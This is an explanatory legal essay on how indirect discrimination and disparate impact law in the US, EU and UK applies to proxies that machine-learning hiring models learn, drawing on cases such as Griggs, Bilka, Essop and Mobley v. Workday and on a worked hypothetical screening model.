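# Applying indirect discrimination law to proxies that models learn

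## What indirect discrimination law asks, and how a model learns a proxy

Discrimination law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, as when an employer refuses to hire women as drivers. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without being able to justify it. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall. The rule applies to every applicant but excludes far more women than men, and the employer will struggle to defend it if a step stool would let shorter people reach the shelves. The nearest US terms are disparate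 treatment for direct discrimination and disparate impact for indirect discrimination.

A direct discrimination claim depends on the reason for the treatment. Under section 13 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, a person discriminates by treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic", and the section allows the treatment to be justified only where that characteristic is age. An indirect claim starts from the effect of a practice, and the claimant need not show a bad motive, but the employer, lender or landlord can defend the practice by showing that it is justified despite that effect.

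Judges and legislators developed indirect discrimination law for rules that somebody had written down. Many employers, lenders and public authorities now make decisions with the help of machine-learning models, which learn how to sort people from records of past cases. Such a model can end up sorting by race or sex even though neither appears in its data and nobody designed it to. The two cases that shaped the legal test show how much it relied on the rule having an author.

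### The diploma rule at Duke Power

The US Supreme Court created the doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The Fourth Circuit's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1970), the appeals court ruling it reviewed, records the facts. Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until August 1966, no Black employee had worked outside the Labor Department, whose staff did the janitorial work, mixed mortar and collected garbage. The best job in Labor paid $1.565 an hour, less than the $1.705 paid for the lowest-paid job anywhere else in the plant.

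In 1955 the company began to require a high school education of anyone it hired outside Labor, and of existing staff who wanted to move up from the lower departments. In July 1965, the month Title VII (the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964) took effect, it added two commercial aptitude tests for new recruits to every department but Labor. These were the Wonderlic, a twelve-minute test of general intelligence, and the Bennett, a test of mechanical comprehension. From that September, existing employees without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing both tests.

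None of these rules mentioned race. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the US government's lawyers, Griswold, Leonard and colleagues (1970), showed the Supreme Court why the rules still disadvantaged Black workers much more. Nationwide, 34.6% of white men over 25 had completed twelve years of schooling, compared with 12.8% of non-white men. The tests were even stricter than the schooling requirement, because Duke Power had set the pass marks at the national median for high school graduates. About half of all graduates would have failed a test meant to substitute for graduating.

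These requirements had little connection to the work. The company admitted that it had not formally studied whether a diploma helped anyone do the jobs. Its own expert conceded that the tests did not measure the capacity to do any particular job. The company used the tests as a proxy for a diploma, and the diploma as a proxy for the training and judgment it assumed its workers needed. Griswold and colleagues pointed out that white employees without a diploma had been doing the better jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion.

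Thirteen Black employees sued. The appeals court gave relief to the six who lacked a diploma and had joined before 1955, because the new rule had kept them in Labor while white colleagues with no more schooling already held better jobs. It refused relief to four others who had joined after the rule came in. In their case, the majority held that the company had a genuine business purpose and no intention to discriminate, and that a professionally developed test did not have to relate to the job.

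The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The requirements disproportionately eliminated Black applicants and were not "significantly related to successful job performance". The company's good faith did not change the outcome. In a passage quoted by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, the Court said that good intent does not redeem tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to measuring job ability.

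The ruling left employers free to use demanding tests, even ones that Black applicants failed more often. In its brief, the government accepted that a diploma rule would be lawful if the work really required one. Duke Power lost because it had chosen a criterion with a large racial effect and could not show that it was related to the work.

### The pension rule at Bilka

*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts that US law on disparate impact influenced EU law. The European Court of Justice gave the European version its lasting form in a dispute about pensions. Bilka, part of a German department-store group, excluded part-time staff from its occupational pension scheme, apart from a limited concession in 1973, and far more women than men worked part-time. An employee, Weber von Hartz, challenged the exclusion under the EEC Treaty's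 guarantee of equal pay.

*Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (Darmon, 1985), the independent legal advice that the Court receives before it rules, reports why Bilka said it needed to favour full-time staff. The company argued that shop workers had been scarce before 1977 and that few people wanted to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The United Kingdom, which intervened in the case, argued that the equal-pay guarantee applied only where the employer intended to discriminate, and that a court should not substitute its own judgment for the employer's when assessing business policy.

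In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the ECJ did not require proof of intention. It held that excluding part-timers from a pension scheme infringes the Treaty if the exclusion affects far more women than men, unless the employer shows that objective factors unrelated to sex justify it. The measure must correspond to a real need of the business and be appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. The Court left the German courts, which alone could find the facts, to decide whether Bilka's policy met this test. It also held that an employer does not have to design its pension scheme around the difficulties of people with family responsibilities.

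This test requires more than a business reason. An employer may have a real need to keep part-time work to a minimum. But if excluding part-timers from the pension scheme does little to meet that need, the exclusion is not appropriate. If it works, but no better than higher pay for Saturday shifts would, it is hard to call it necessary. A court can apply the test only if it knows what the measure was for. Bilka could explain that, and so could Duke Power, which said that its business had become more complex and some of its staff could not keep up.

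### Three texts and their burdens of proof

Congress wrote the *Griggs* doctrine into Title VII in 1991, at section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the US Code. The claimant must first point to a particular employment practice and demonstrate that it causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", a standard that *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Waxman, Lee and colleagues) quotes in a dispute over a cutoff score on an entry-level employment test. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by demonstrating that an alternative practice with less impact would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The U.S. Code (2010) defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of production and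 persuasion, so whoever must demonstrate a point has to bring evidence on it and convince the court.

Title VII covers only employment, but courts and agencies have also applied disparate impact under other federal statutes, including those on housing, lending and age discrimination. Federal agencies have been retreating from enforcing disparate impact since a 2025 executive order.

In EU law, Article 2(2)(b) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines indirect discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary. This exception closely follows *Bilka*. The directive covers work,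 education, healthcare, housing, and goods and services. Other directives use similar wording for sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but cover a narrower range of activities. Under Article 8, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was no breach. Member states may allow claimants to establish those facts with statistics.

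Section 19 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* uses the same phrase, "provision, criterion or practice", and divides the test into four conditions:

- the respondent applies the practice, or would apply it, to people who do not share the claimant's characteristic;
- it puts, or would put, people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage;
- it puts, or would put, the claimant at that disadvantage;
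- the respondent cannot show it to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

Under section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010*, if the facts would allow a court to find a contravention in the absence of any other explanation, the court must find one unless the respondent shows otherwise. It was unclear for a time whether claimants still had to prove those initial facts under this wording. Local Government Lawyer reports that the UK Supreme Court decided in *Efobi* that they must, on the balance of probabilities.

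| | Title VII, section 2000e-2(k) | Directive 2000/43, Articles 2(2)(b) and 8 | *Equality Act 2010*, sections 19 and 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant attacks | A particular employment practice | A provision, criterion or practice | A provision, criterion or practice |
| What the claimant must prove | The practice causes a disparate impact | Facts from which a court may presume indirect discrimination | Facts from which a court could find group disadvantage and the claimant's own disadvantage |
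| What the respondent must prove | Job-relatedness and business necessity | A legitimate aim, with appropriate and necessary means | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| Who must deal with less discriminatory alternatives | The claimant, as a separate third step | The respondent, in proving necessity | The respondent, in proving proportionality |

The rules in the last row differ greatly in practice. In Europe and the UK, the respondent has to prove that its measure is necessary. A measure is not necessary if a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. An American employer that has proved business necessity can wait for the claimant to find such an alternative. If neither side brings evidence on whether one exists, the American claimant loses, while the European or British respondent may have failed to prove necessity.

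Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has allowed people in Britain who do not share the protected characteristic to sue if they suffer "substantively the same disadvantage" as those who do. This could matter for models, because a model that marks people down for a pattern of traits common in one ethnic group will also mark down people outside that group who fit the pattern.

### How a model comes to use a characteristic it was never given

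A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, that stands in for a protected characteristic. Postcode is the textbook example. An employer that wants to keep out an ethnic group concentrated in a few districts can reject applicants from those districts without mentioning ethnicity. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls this masking, and adds that discrimination by proxy is probably more often accidental than deliberate. The law usually treats accidental discrimination by proxy as indirect discrimination, though a close enough proxy may raise the question of direct discrimination. Whatever the motive, a postcode rule is convenient for a court because somebody specified it and anyone can read it.

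A learned proxy, by contrast, arises during training, when an algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions of an outcome, *Y*, from inputs, *X*, fit past records as closely as possible. In hiring, *X* might be everything on an application form except sex and ethnicity, and *Y* might be whether a past recruit earned a good rating. If *X* is associated with a protected characteristic, *A*, and *A* is associated with *Y*, then information about *A* in *X* can make the predictions more accurate, and the model will tend to learn to use it.

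A standard identity in probability makes the mechanism exact. Let *A* take the values 1 and 0 for two groups. A model that fits the records as well as possible will predict, for each applicant, the average of *Y* among people with the same inputs, and that average splits in two:

E[*Y* | *X*] = P(*A*=1 | *X*) × E[*Y* | *X*, *A*=1] + P(*A*=0 | *X*) × E[*Y* | *X*, *A*=0]

The P terms are the chances that someone with these inputs belongs to each group. The E terms on the right are the average outcomes for people with these inputs in each group. When those averages differ, the best prediction depends on the chances of belonging to each group, even though the model has no column for *A* and never calculates those chances as a separate step.

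Suppose managers rated 60% of past recruits from one group as good and 40% from another, and a model's only input is postcode, which has no bearing on the work. In a district where 90% of recruits came from the first group, the best prediction of the share rated good is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. In a district with the proportions reversed, it is 42%. The model is using postcode as a measure of group membership, so two equally good applicants, one from each district, get scores 16 points apart.

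If the two averages are equal, *A* does not help predict *Y* once *X* is known, so training does not push the model to reconstruct *A*. The model's scores can still differ between groups if the groups differ in the inputs that predict the outcome, such as schooling for a job that requires it. An indirect discrimination claim starts from a practice's effect, so a claimant can challenge the practice whether or not the averages are equal. Whether they are equal is likely to matter when the deployer (the employer or other body that uses the model) tries to justify the practice.

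Removing the protected characteristic from the data does not break these links. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that in lending, ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information. The association between *A* and *Y* also has several sources. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications based on its past admissions decisions. Those decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced that bias.

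The definition of *Y* alone can tie it to ethnic background, even without prejudiced records. A company might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and bad train services will make them late more often. They will then be classed as good employees less often, however well they do the rest of the job.

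*Now You See Me Now You Don't*, following earlier work, calls a single feature linked to the protected characteristic, such as postcode in the example above, a simple proxy. A complex proxy is a set of features that are linked to the characteristic in combination, so checking the inputs one by one is not much help in finding it. Suppose half of each group owns a car and half of each group has worked nights. Neither fact alone helps predict group membership. But if everyone in one group fits both descriptions or neither, and everyone in the other fits exactly one, the two facts together identify the group with certainty.

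In real data, a proxy is probably more often a combination of many weak clues. Suppose two groups are the same size, and five traits are each 1.5 times as common in the first group as in the second and independent of one another within each group. Someone with all five traits then has about an 88% probability of belonging to the first group. An auditor would not see any one of these traits as a stand-in for race or sex, and a model with hundreds of inputs can combine far more than five.

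People still decide to use such a model, pick the outcome it should predict, gather the records and set the pass mark. But nobody need have chosen the combination of inputs that stands in for a protected characteristic, or the weight it carries in the score. Duke Power could at least say why it wanted diplomas. An employer asked why its model marks down a certain mixture of job history, address and hobbies may have no answer except that the mixture predicted ratings in the past. That answer gives a court little help in deciding whether the mixture is related to the job or necessary. The legal standard was already loose. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) says that indirect discrimination rests on open-ended standards that are often difficult to apply. It is unclear whether a test that requires someone to justify a criterion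 can work when no one selected the criterion.

### An invented hiring model

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. The model scores 10,000 people, 6,000 in group W and 4,000 in group B, without receiving group membership as an input. It passes 2,400 applicants from group W (40%) and 1,000 from group B (25%).

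## Identifying the practice and who answers for it

The invented employer's model passes 40% of applicants from group W and 25% from group B. A rejected applicant from group B who wants to sue must first decide whether to challenge the model as a whole, one of its inputs, the pass mark, or the employer's decision to use a model at all. Her choice affects what she has to prove, what the employer has to justify, and what could replace the practice if she wins.

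At the start, it is easiest for a claimant to challenge the whole model, because the two pass rates are already evidence of its effect and she does not need to know how it reaches a score. But the employer can then defend the model as a whole. If the scores predict performance fairly well overall, that defence may succeed even if part of the model does little except track group membership.

If she challenges one input, such as gaps in employment, the employer has to defend that input on its own, and the remedy is easy, since the employer can remove the input and retrain the model. But she has to show that this input causes the disparity, and with a learned proxy perhaps no single input does. In the earlier example, five weak clues together gave an 88% probability of group membership, and removing one of them only lowers it to about 84%.

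A pass mark is at least a number that somebody picked, like the marks Duke Power set for its tests. Suppose a lower mark would pass 60% of group W and 50% of group B. The gap would narrow from 15 points to 10, and the claimant would have an alternative that needs no new model. But the employer would have to consider 5,600 people instead of 3,400, and it will argue that this is a real burden. Lowering the mark also leaves the scores, and any proxy in them, unchanged. If the employer interviews people in order of score, group B will still be further back.

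Challenging the decision to use a model at all requires comparing the model with what the employer would otherwise have done. If the employer's recruiters used to pass 40% of group W and 35% of group B, the model made the disparity worse, and going back to recruiters is an obvious alternative. If they used to pass 40% and 20%, the claim looks weak. This challenge best suits a case in which an employer bought a tool and let it reject people without first testing it on the employer's own applicants.

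### The US requirement of a particular practice

US claimants must be the most specific, because Title VII makes them prove the effect of each practice they challenge. Pointing to an unbalanced workforce is not enough. However, if a claimant demonstrates that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the process as one practice. This is the only exception. A memorandum that Congress designated as the official guide to this part of the 1991 Act gives the example of an employer using height and weight requirements together to measure strength.

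The exception looks useful against learned proxies, because their inputs often matter only in combination. In the earlier example, a court that tested car ownership and night work separately would miss the problem. But a claimant may not need the exception if the court accepts the model as a single practice. The Supreme Court judged each of Duke Power's tests as a whole, without asking which questions Black applicants had got wrong.

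The exception probably matters more when hiring has several stages, as when one program extracts skills from CVs, another scores them, and a recruiter decides. If the employer logged who dropped out at each stage, the claimant can separate the stages and so must do so. The exception applies only under Title VII. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the 1991 amendments did not change the federal age discrimination statute.

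*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) is the standard example of claimants failing to identify the practice they were challenging. About 1.5 million current and former female employees wanted to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion. The company had left those decisions largely to local managers, and the women said that managers used this discretion to favour men. The Supreme Court had accepted in 1988 that leaving decisions to managers' discretion can count as an employment practice. But it refused to let the Wal-Mart case go ahead as a class action because the women had not identified a common way in which thousands of managers used their discretion, so evidence of bias in one store did little to show bias in another.

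The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. It contrasted the managers' decisions with a biased test, which would give every applicant who took it the same complaint. A screening model looks more like the test than like the managers' decisions.

### The looser European phrase

The EU and UK tests refer to a "provision, criterion or practice" and do not require the claimant to isolate a particular element. In *Allonby v Accrington and Rossendale College* (2001), the English Court of Appeal held that the claimant chooses which requirement to challenge. If she describes it realistically, the employer cannot defeat the claim by describing the same facts as a different, harmless requirement. An applicant could therefore challenge a requirement to reach a certain score on a model without identifying the input that lowered her score.

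In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a one-off decision about one person is not a practice unless the employer would treat similar cases the same way. A screening model easily meets that condition because it is meant to score later applicants too, but a recruiter's single decision to override the model for her own reasons may not meet it.

EU law has gone further where nobody outside the company can see the criteria. In *Danfoss* (1989), the ECJ considered a Danish employer that paid individual supplements without telling staff how it set them. The court held that if such a system totally lacks transparency, a woman only has to show that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its practice is not discriminatory. The case concerned pay, but the reasoning would suit a hiring model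 whose workings applicants cannot see. A European claimant who frames her case broadly still faces the disadvantage described above, because the employer can justify the practice just as broadly.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Duke Power wrote its own rules, but an employer today can subscribe to another company's model. The leading case on who is then legally responsible is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells human resources software, including tools for screening applicants. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleged that companies using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and in 2023 he sued Workday, not the companies. So far the court has ruled only on which claims can proceed and in what form. It has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

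His first complaint failed because he had not identified the practice. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reported that the court could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging.

He tried again, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated such a function to Workday. His allegations included a rejection he received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he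 applied.

Lin compared this with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did more than apply criteria that employers had set. By this reasoning, a vendor's exposure to liability grows as its model determines more of the criteria, so a vendor whose model learns a proxy is more exposed than one whose software applies a customer's written rule.

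She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin observed that if the vendor could not be liable either, it seemed that nobody would be.

Workday objected that Mobley had not named a specific practice, because its tools varied from customer to customer. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the tools shared a discriminatory component, since so many employers in different industries had rejected him, and that this was enough at that stage. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it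 finds candidates for employers.

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty that they could join his age claim. She found in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday argued that customers could turn the AI features on or off, and that the effect of one tool would depend on each customer's existing workforce. Lin replied that the group included only people whom the AI had assessed, and that a single policy can have a discriminatory effect overall even if the effect is larger at some employers than at others.

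The standard was low, "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and the order's only consequence was that possible members would receive a notice. Lin expressly left Workday free to prove later that its system does not work in a unified way.

The next dispute was whether the age discrimination statute allows job applicants, as well as existing employees, to bring disparate impact claims. On 6 March 2026 Lin held that it does. HR Dive (2026) notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the opposite. The split matters for screening models because they mostly judge applicants. In the states those courts cover, an applicant cannot use the federal statute to challenge a model for its effect on older people. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin refused Workday permission to appeal immediately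 in July, because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end.

On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held a vendor directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. She also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment. In March, Lin had dismissed an earlier version of this claim because it did not describe how the tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. On the disability claim, the June ruling settled only that the plaintiff had permission to add the new allegations.

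Workday denies discriminating and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, it does not rebut a claim about learned proxies, because models learn them without anyone intending it.

The parties are again disputing how to define the practice. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed those classes in two filings on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argued that the case concerns three separate features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. If Lin breaks up the age group, its members will have to sue one by one. According to Mills's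 *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

An employer remains liable even when its vendor is also liable. In her 2024 order, Lin repeated the settled rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating functions such as hiring. Mills reports that a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, expressly bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

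In Britain, the deployer is the natural defendant, because section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers whoever applies the practice. Under sections 109 and 110, an employer is liable for what its agent does with its authority, and the agent can be liable too, but only if the act amounts to a breach by the employer. A company that only supplies software may not be an agent in the ordinary legal sense. Section 112 also forbids knowingly helping someone else to discriminate, but a vendor that never tested its model for proxies could say that it did not know.

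### Whether a model is a single practice

Legal scholars disagree about how well the law suits models. Pauline Kim, in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), called disparate impact doctrine "a poor fit" for data-driven decisions. One of her reasons is that an employer can almost always justify a model by showing that it is statistically related to the job, because the model consists of correlations with some measure of job performance.

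In September 2026, by contrast, Yunsieg Kim and Eisler argued in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was designed for. They reason that a model applies the same criteria to everyone, and that an expert can rerun it with altered inputs and measure what changes. The model is also a single process, whereas a manager's judgment mixes stated criteria, habit, mood and unconscious bias. In their view, the model is therefore the identifiable practice that the women in *Wal-Mart* lacked. They blame the scarcity of successful cases on claimants' lack of information about models, not on the law.

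Lin's phrase "unified policy", which they cite as support, is weaker support than they suggest. Lin was applying a lenient standard and describing what Mobley had alleged, before seeing the evidence on whether it was true.

Kim and Eisler's argument still applies when a model's outputs vary randomly. A large language model may give the same CV different scores on different days, but if it passes group W 40% of the time and group B 25% of the time, an auditor can measure that difference by running it often enough. They cite a study in which language models assessed about 361,000 CVs and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. Randomness makes an individual's claim harder, because she might have passed on another run. Lin's 2025 order partly addresses this problem. An applicant who asks the court to stop the practice need only show that she had to compete on an unequal footing, though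 she may have to show more to get damages.

Retraining makes the practice harder to identify, because a model is consistent only until someone updates it. Suppose the hypothetical employer retrained its model after the first 5,000 applicants, with the two groups in the same proportions before and after. The old version passed 40% of group W and 15% of group B, and the new one passes 40% and 35%. Together they produce the overall rates of 40% and 25%, although neither version passed 25% of group B. A claimant whom the old version rejected has a strong case, much stronger than that of someone whom the new version rejected, but an expert can rerun the old version only if somebody kept it. A claimant could instead define the practice as the employer's continuing use of the model, including updates, but she would then have to explain why the combined rates fairly describe it.

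If a vendor's tool adapts to each employer, the comparison with *Wal-Mart* starts to favour the vendor. Mobley alleged that one Workday tool observes which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. Workday says the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. If a tool worked as alleged, every customer would share the same learning procedure, but each customer's version could learn a different proxy, or none. The vendor could then argue that these versions may differ in their biases, as Wal-Mart's managers could. The claimants' best reply is that the learning procedure is itself the practice. They would have to show that it tends to produce discriminatory versions across many customers, which is harder than showing that one version discriminates.

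How much differences in configuration matter depends mainly on who the defendant is. Kim and Eisler's argument holds up well when an applicant sues one employer, because only that employer's settings are at issue. Suing a vendor is attractive because one case could cover thousands of applicants, but the argument is weaker there because those applicants may have faced different settings. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each configures these features for itself.

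Kim and Eisler accept in a footnote that the relevant practice is harder to identify when proxies do not match protected classes neatly. They also note that an applicant may face a chain of algorithms for intake, CV parsing and final scoring, without knowing which of them did what. They treat this as a gap in information. But even an applicant with full information would have to decide which algorithm to challenge, and under Title VII she would have to show that it caused the disparity.

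## Showing that a group is disadvantaged

If the rejected applicant from group B challenges the employer's model as a whole, including its pass mark, she must show that it disadvantages her group. To do so, she chooses a pool of people and an outcome to count, compares the two groups' rates of that outcome, tests whether chance could explain the difference, and decides whether to adjust for other differences between the groups. British and American courts differ on how much she must also prove about the cause of the disadvantage.

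### The unexplained test at the Home Office

The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). Mr Essop was an immigration officer. To become eligible for promotion to certain grades, he and his colleagues had to pass the Core Skills Assessment, a test that was the same for every post. Candidates who passed then took a second test specific to the job.

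In 2010, a firm of occupational psychologists reported to the Home Office on candidates' pass rates. According to the judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white pass rate, and the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or older was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. These figures are ratios, so if half the white candidates had passed, about a fifth of the minority candidates would have. In each case the judgment puts the likelihood of such a result arising by chance at 0.1%, but nobody knew the reason for either gap.

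Essop was the lead claimant among 49 people who had failed the test. The Home Office argued that they had to prove why their groups did worse. Otherwise, it said, nobody could tell whether a particular claimant had suffered the same disadvantage as the rest of their group. The employment tribunal agreed, the appeal tribunal did not, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office.

The Supreme Court unanimously found for the employees on this point. Lady Hale reviewed the British and EU definitions of indirect discrimination since 1975 and found that none expressly required an explanation of why a practice disadvantages a group. She gave the example of chess, where women's grades have been lower than men's on average, without any agreed explanation. An employer that required a high grade would still put women at a disadvantage. Claimants must show a causal link between the practice and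 the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves, but they do not have to show why that link exists.

The Home Office also worried that undeserving claimants would succeed on the "coat tails" of others. Hale replied that an employer can show a particular person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not finishing the test. The Court sent the claims back to the tribunal without deciding whether the test was discriminatory, and the Home Office could still try to justify it.

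The ruling allows a claimant in Britain to challenge a model that nobody can explain. The Core Skills Assessment was as opaque as many models. The Home Office could see who passed, but not what in the test caused the gap in pass rates. An applicant who shows that a model passes 40% of one group and 25% of hers does not have to identify the proxy, or even prove that there is one.

In *Essop v Home Office*, Hale accepted that claimants commonly prove disadvantage with statistics, but added that "a correlation is not the same as a causal link". This is more careful than Lowenthal's (2017) reading of the judgment, which is that claimants can rely on "mere correlation". The distinction makes little difference for a model that rejects everyone below a pass mark, because the pass mark plainly causes each rejection. It matters more if a recruiter sees the score and then decides, since the recruiter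 may be causing the gap between groups.

### Robust causality in the United States

Two years before *Essop*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) put more weight on causation. The Texas housing department distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income homes. The Inclusive Communities Project argued that the department approved too many in minority inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that causes it. This "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for racial disparities "they did not create". The Court feared that, without it, organisations would adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

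When *Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* went back to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the court described the new burden of proof as "more onerous" than the one it had first applied. The Texas Attorney General said the court dismissed the claim because the non-profit had not proved that any of the department's policies caused the disparity.

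A disparity usually has more than one cause. When a postcode rule excludes more of one group, the causes are the rule and where people live. In *Essop*, Hale treated both the practice and the background reason as causes, since removing either would remove the disadvantage. She added that the background reason need not be unlawful or within the employer's control.

Some American courts have required more than evidence that a policy excludes one group more often. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), as summarised by Justia, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Dallas landlords who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers, citing a lack of robust causation. Most voucher holders in the area were Black, but the court objected that the complaint did not suggest the landlords' policy had caused this. The Fourth Circuit had taken the opposite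 approach in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), about a Virginia trailer park that required adult residents to prove their legal status. For that court, it was enough that the rule would exclude Latino residents far more often, although the park had not created that pattern. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* notes that this split makes it difficult for plaintiffs in some circuits to survive a motion to dismiss.

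The split could decide a case about a learned proxy. A model learns proxies from patterns already in the records, so its deployer can often say that it did not create them. If a court accepts that answer, no evidence about the model's output will help the claimant. If the court asks only whether using the model leads to different pass rates, output is very good evidence. Kim and Eisler describe running the model on a set of people, splitting the results by race and measuring the disparity. They argue that the model's opacity does not matter at this stage because the analysis needs only inputs and outputs. This convincingly answers the Home Office's argument, but not the Fifth Circuit's.

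In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied robust causality to machine learning. Two Black homeowners alleged that the insurer's fraud-detection tools subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. They relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders in the Midwest. State Farm had asked 64% of the Black respondents for extra material after they filed a claim, compared with 46% of the white respondents. It had settled 30% of Black respondents' claims within a month, compared with 39% of white respondents'.

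State Farm (2023) objected that the plaintiffs had not identified the algorithms or explained how they were biased. Judge Virginia Kendall let one of the Fair Housing Act claims proceed anyway. She required a statistical disparity, a specific policy (here, using algorithmic tools to process insurance claims) and a causal connection, and found all three plausible. She inferred the connection from the plaintiffs' account of how such tools, especially antifraud tools, are prone to bias.

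At trial the plaintiffs would need more evidence. Their survey covered customers' dealings with State Farm as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the staff who handled claims afterwards. A log of which claims the tools flagged could help separate the two. The hypothetical employer's figures are stronger evidence than the survey because they record what the model itself did.

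The Justice Department wants a stricter reading for employment cases too. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, would require robust causality from the complaint onwards. It would also limit liability to practices that reflect a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Few learned proxies would meet that test, because they are usually unintended.

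### Choosing the pool and the outcome

Mr Naeem's appeal, which the UK Supreme Court decided together with *Essop*, shows how the choice of pool can settle a case. Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain on a pay scale that rose with length of service. Until 2002 the Prison Service had no salaried Muslim chaplains, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to need them. In 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. Muslims were at a disadvantage if the pool was every chaplain, but the appeal tribunal had counted only chaplains appointed since 2002 and found no disadvantage.

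Hale held that the pool should include everyone the practice affects, and the pay scale affected all the chaplains. She also rejected the Court of Appeal's view that the cause of the disadvantage had to be peculiar to Muslims. Naeem still lost, because the tribunal had found the pay scale justified during the Prison Service's transition to a shorter one.

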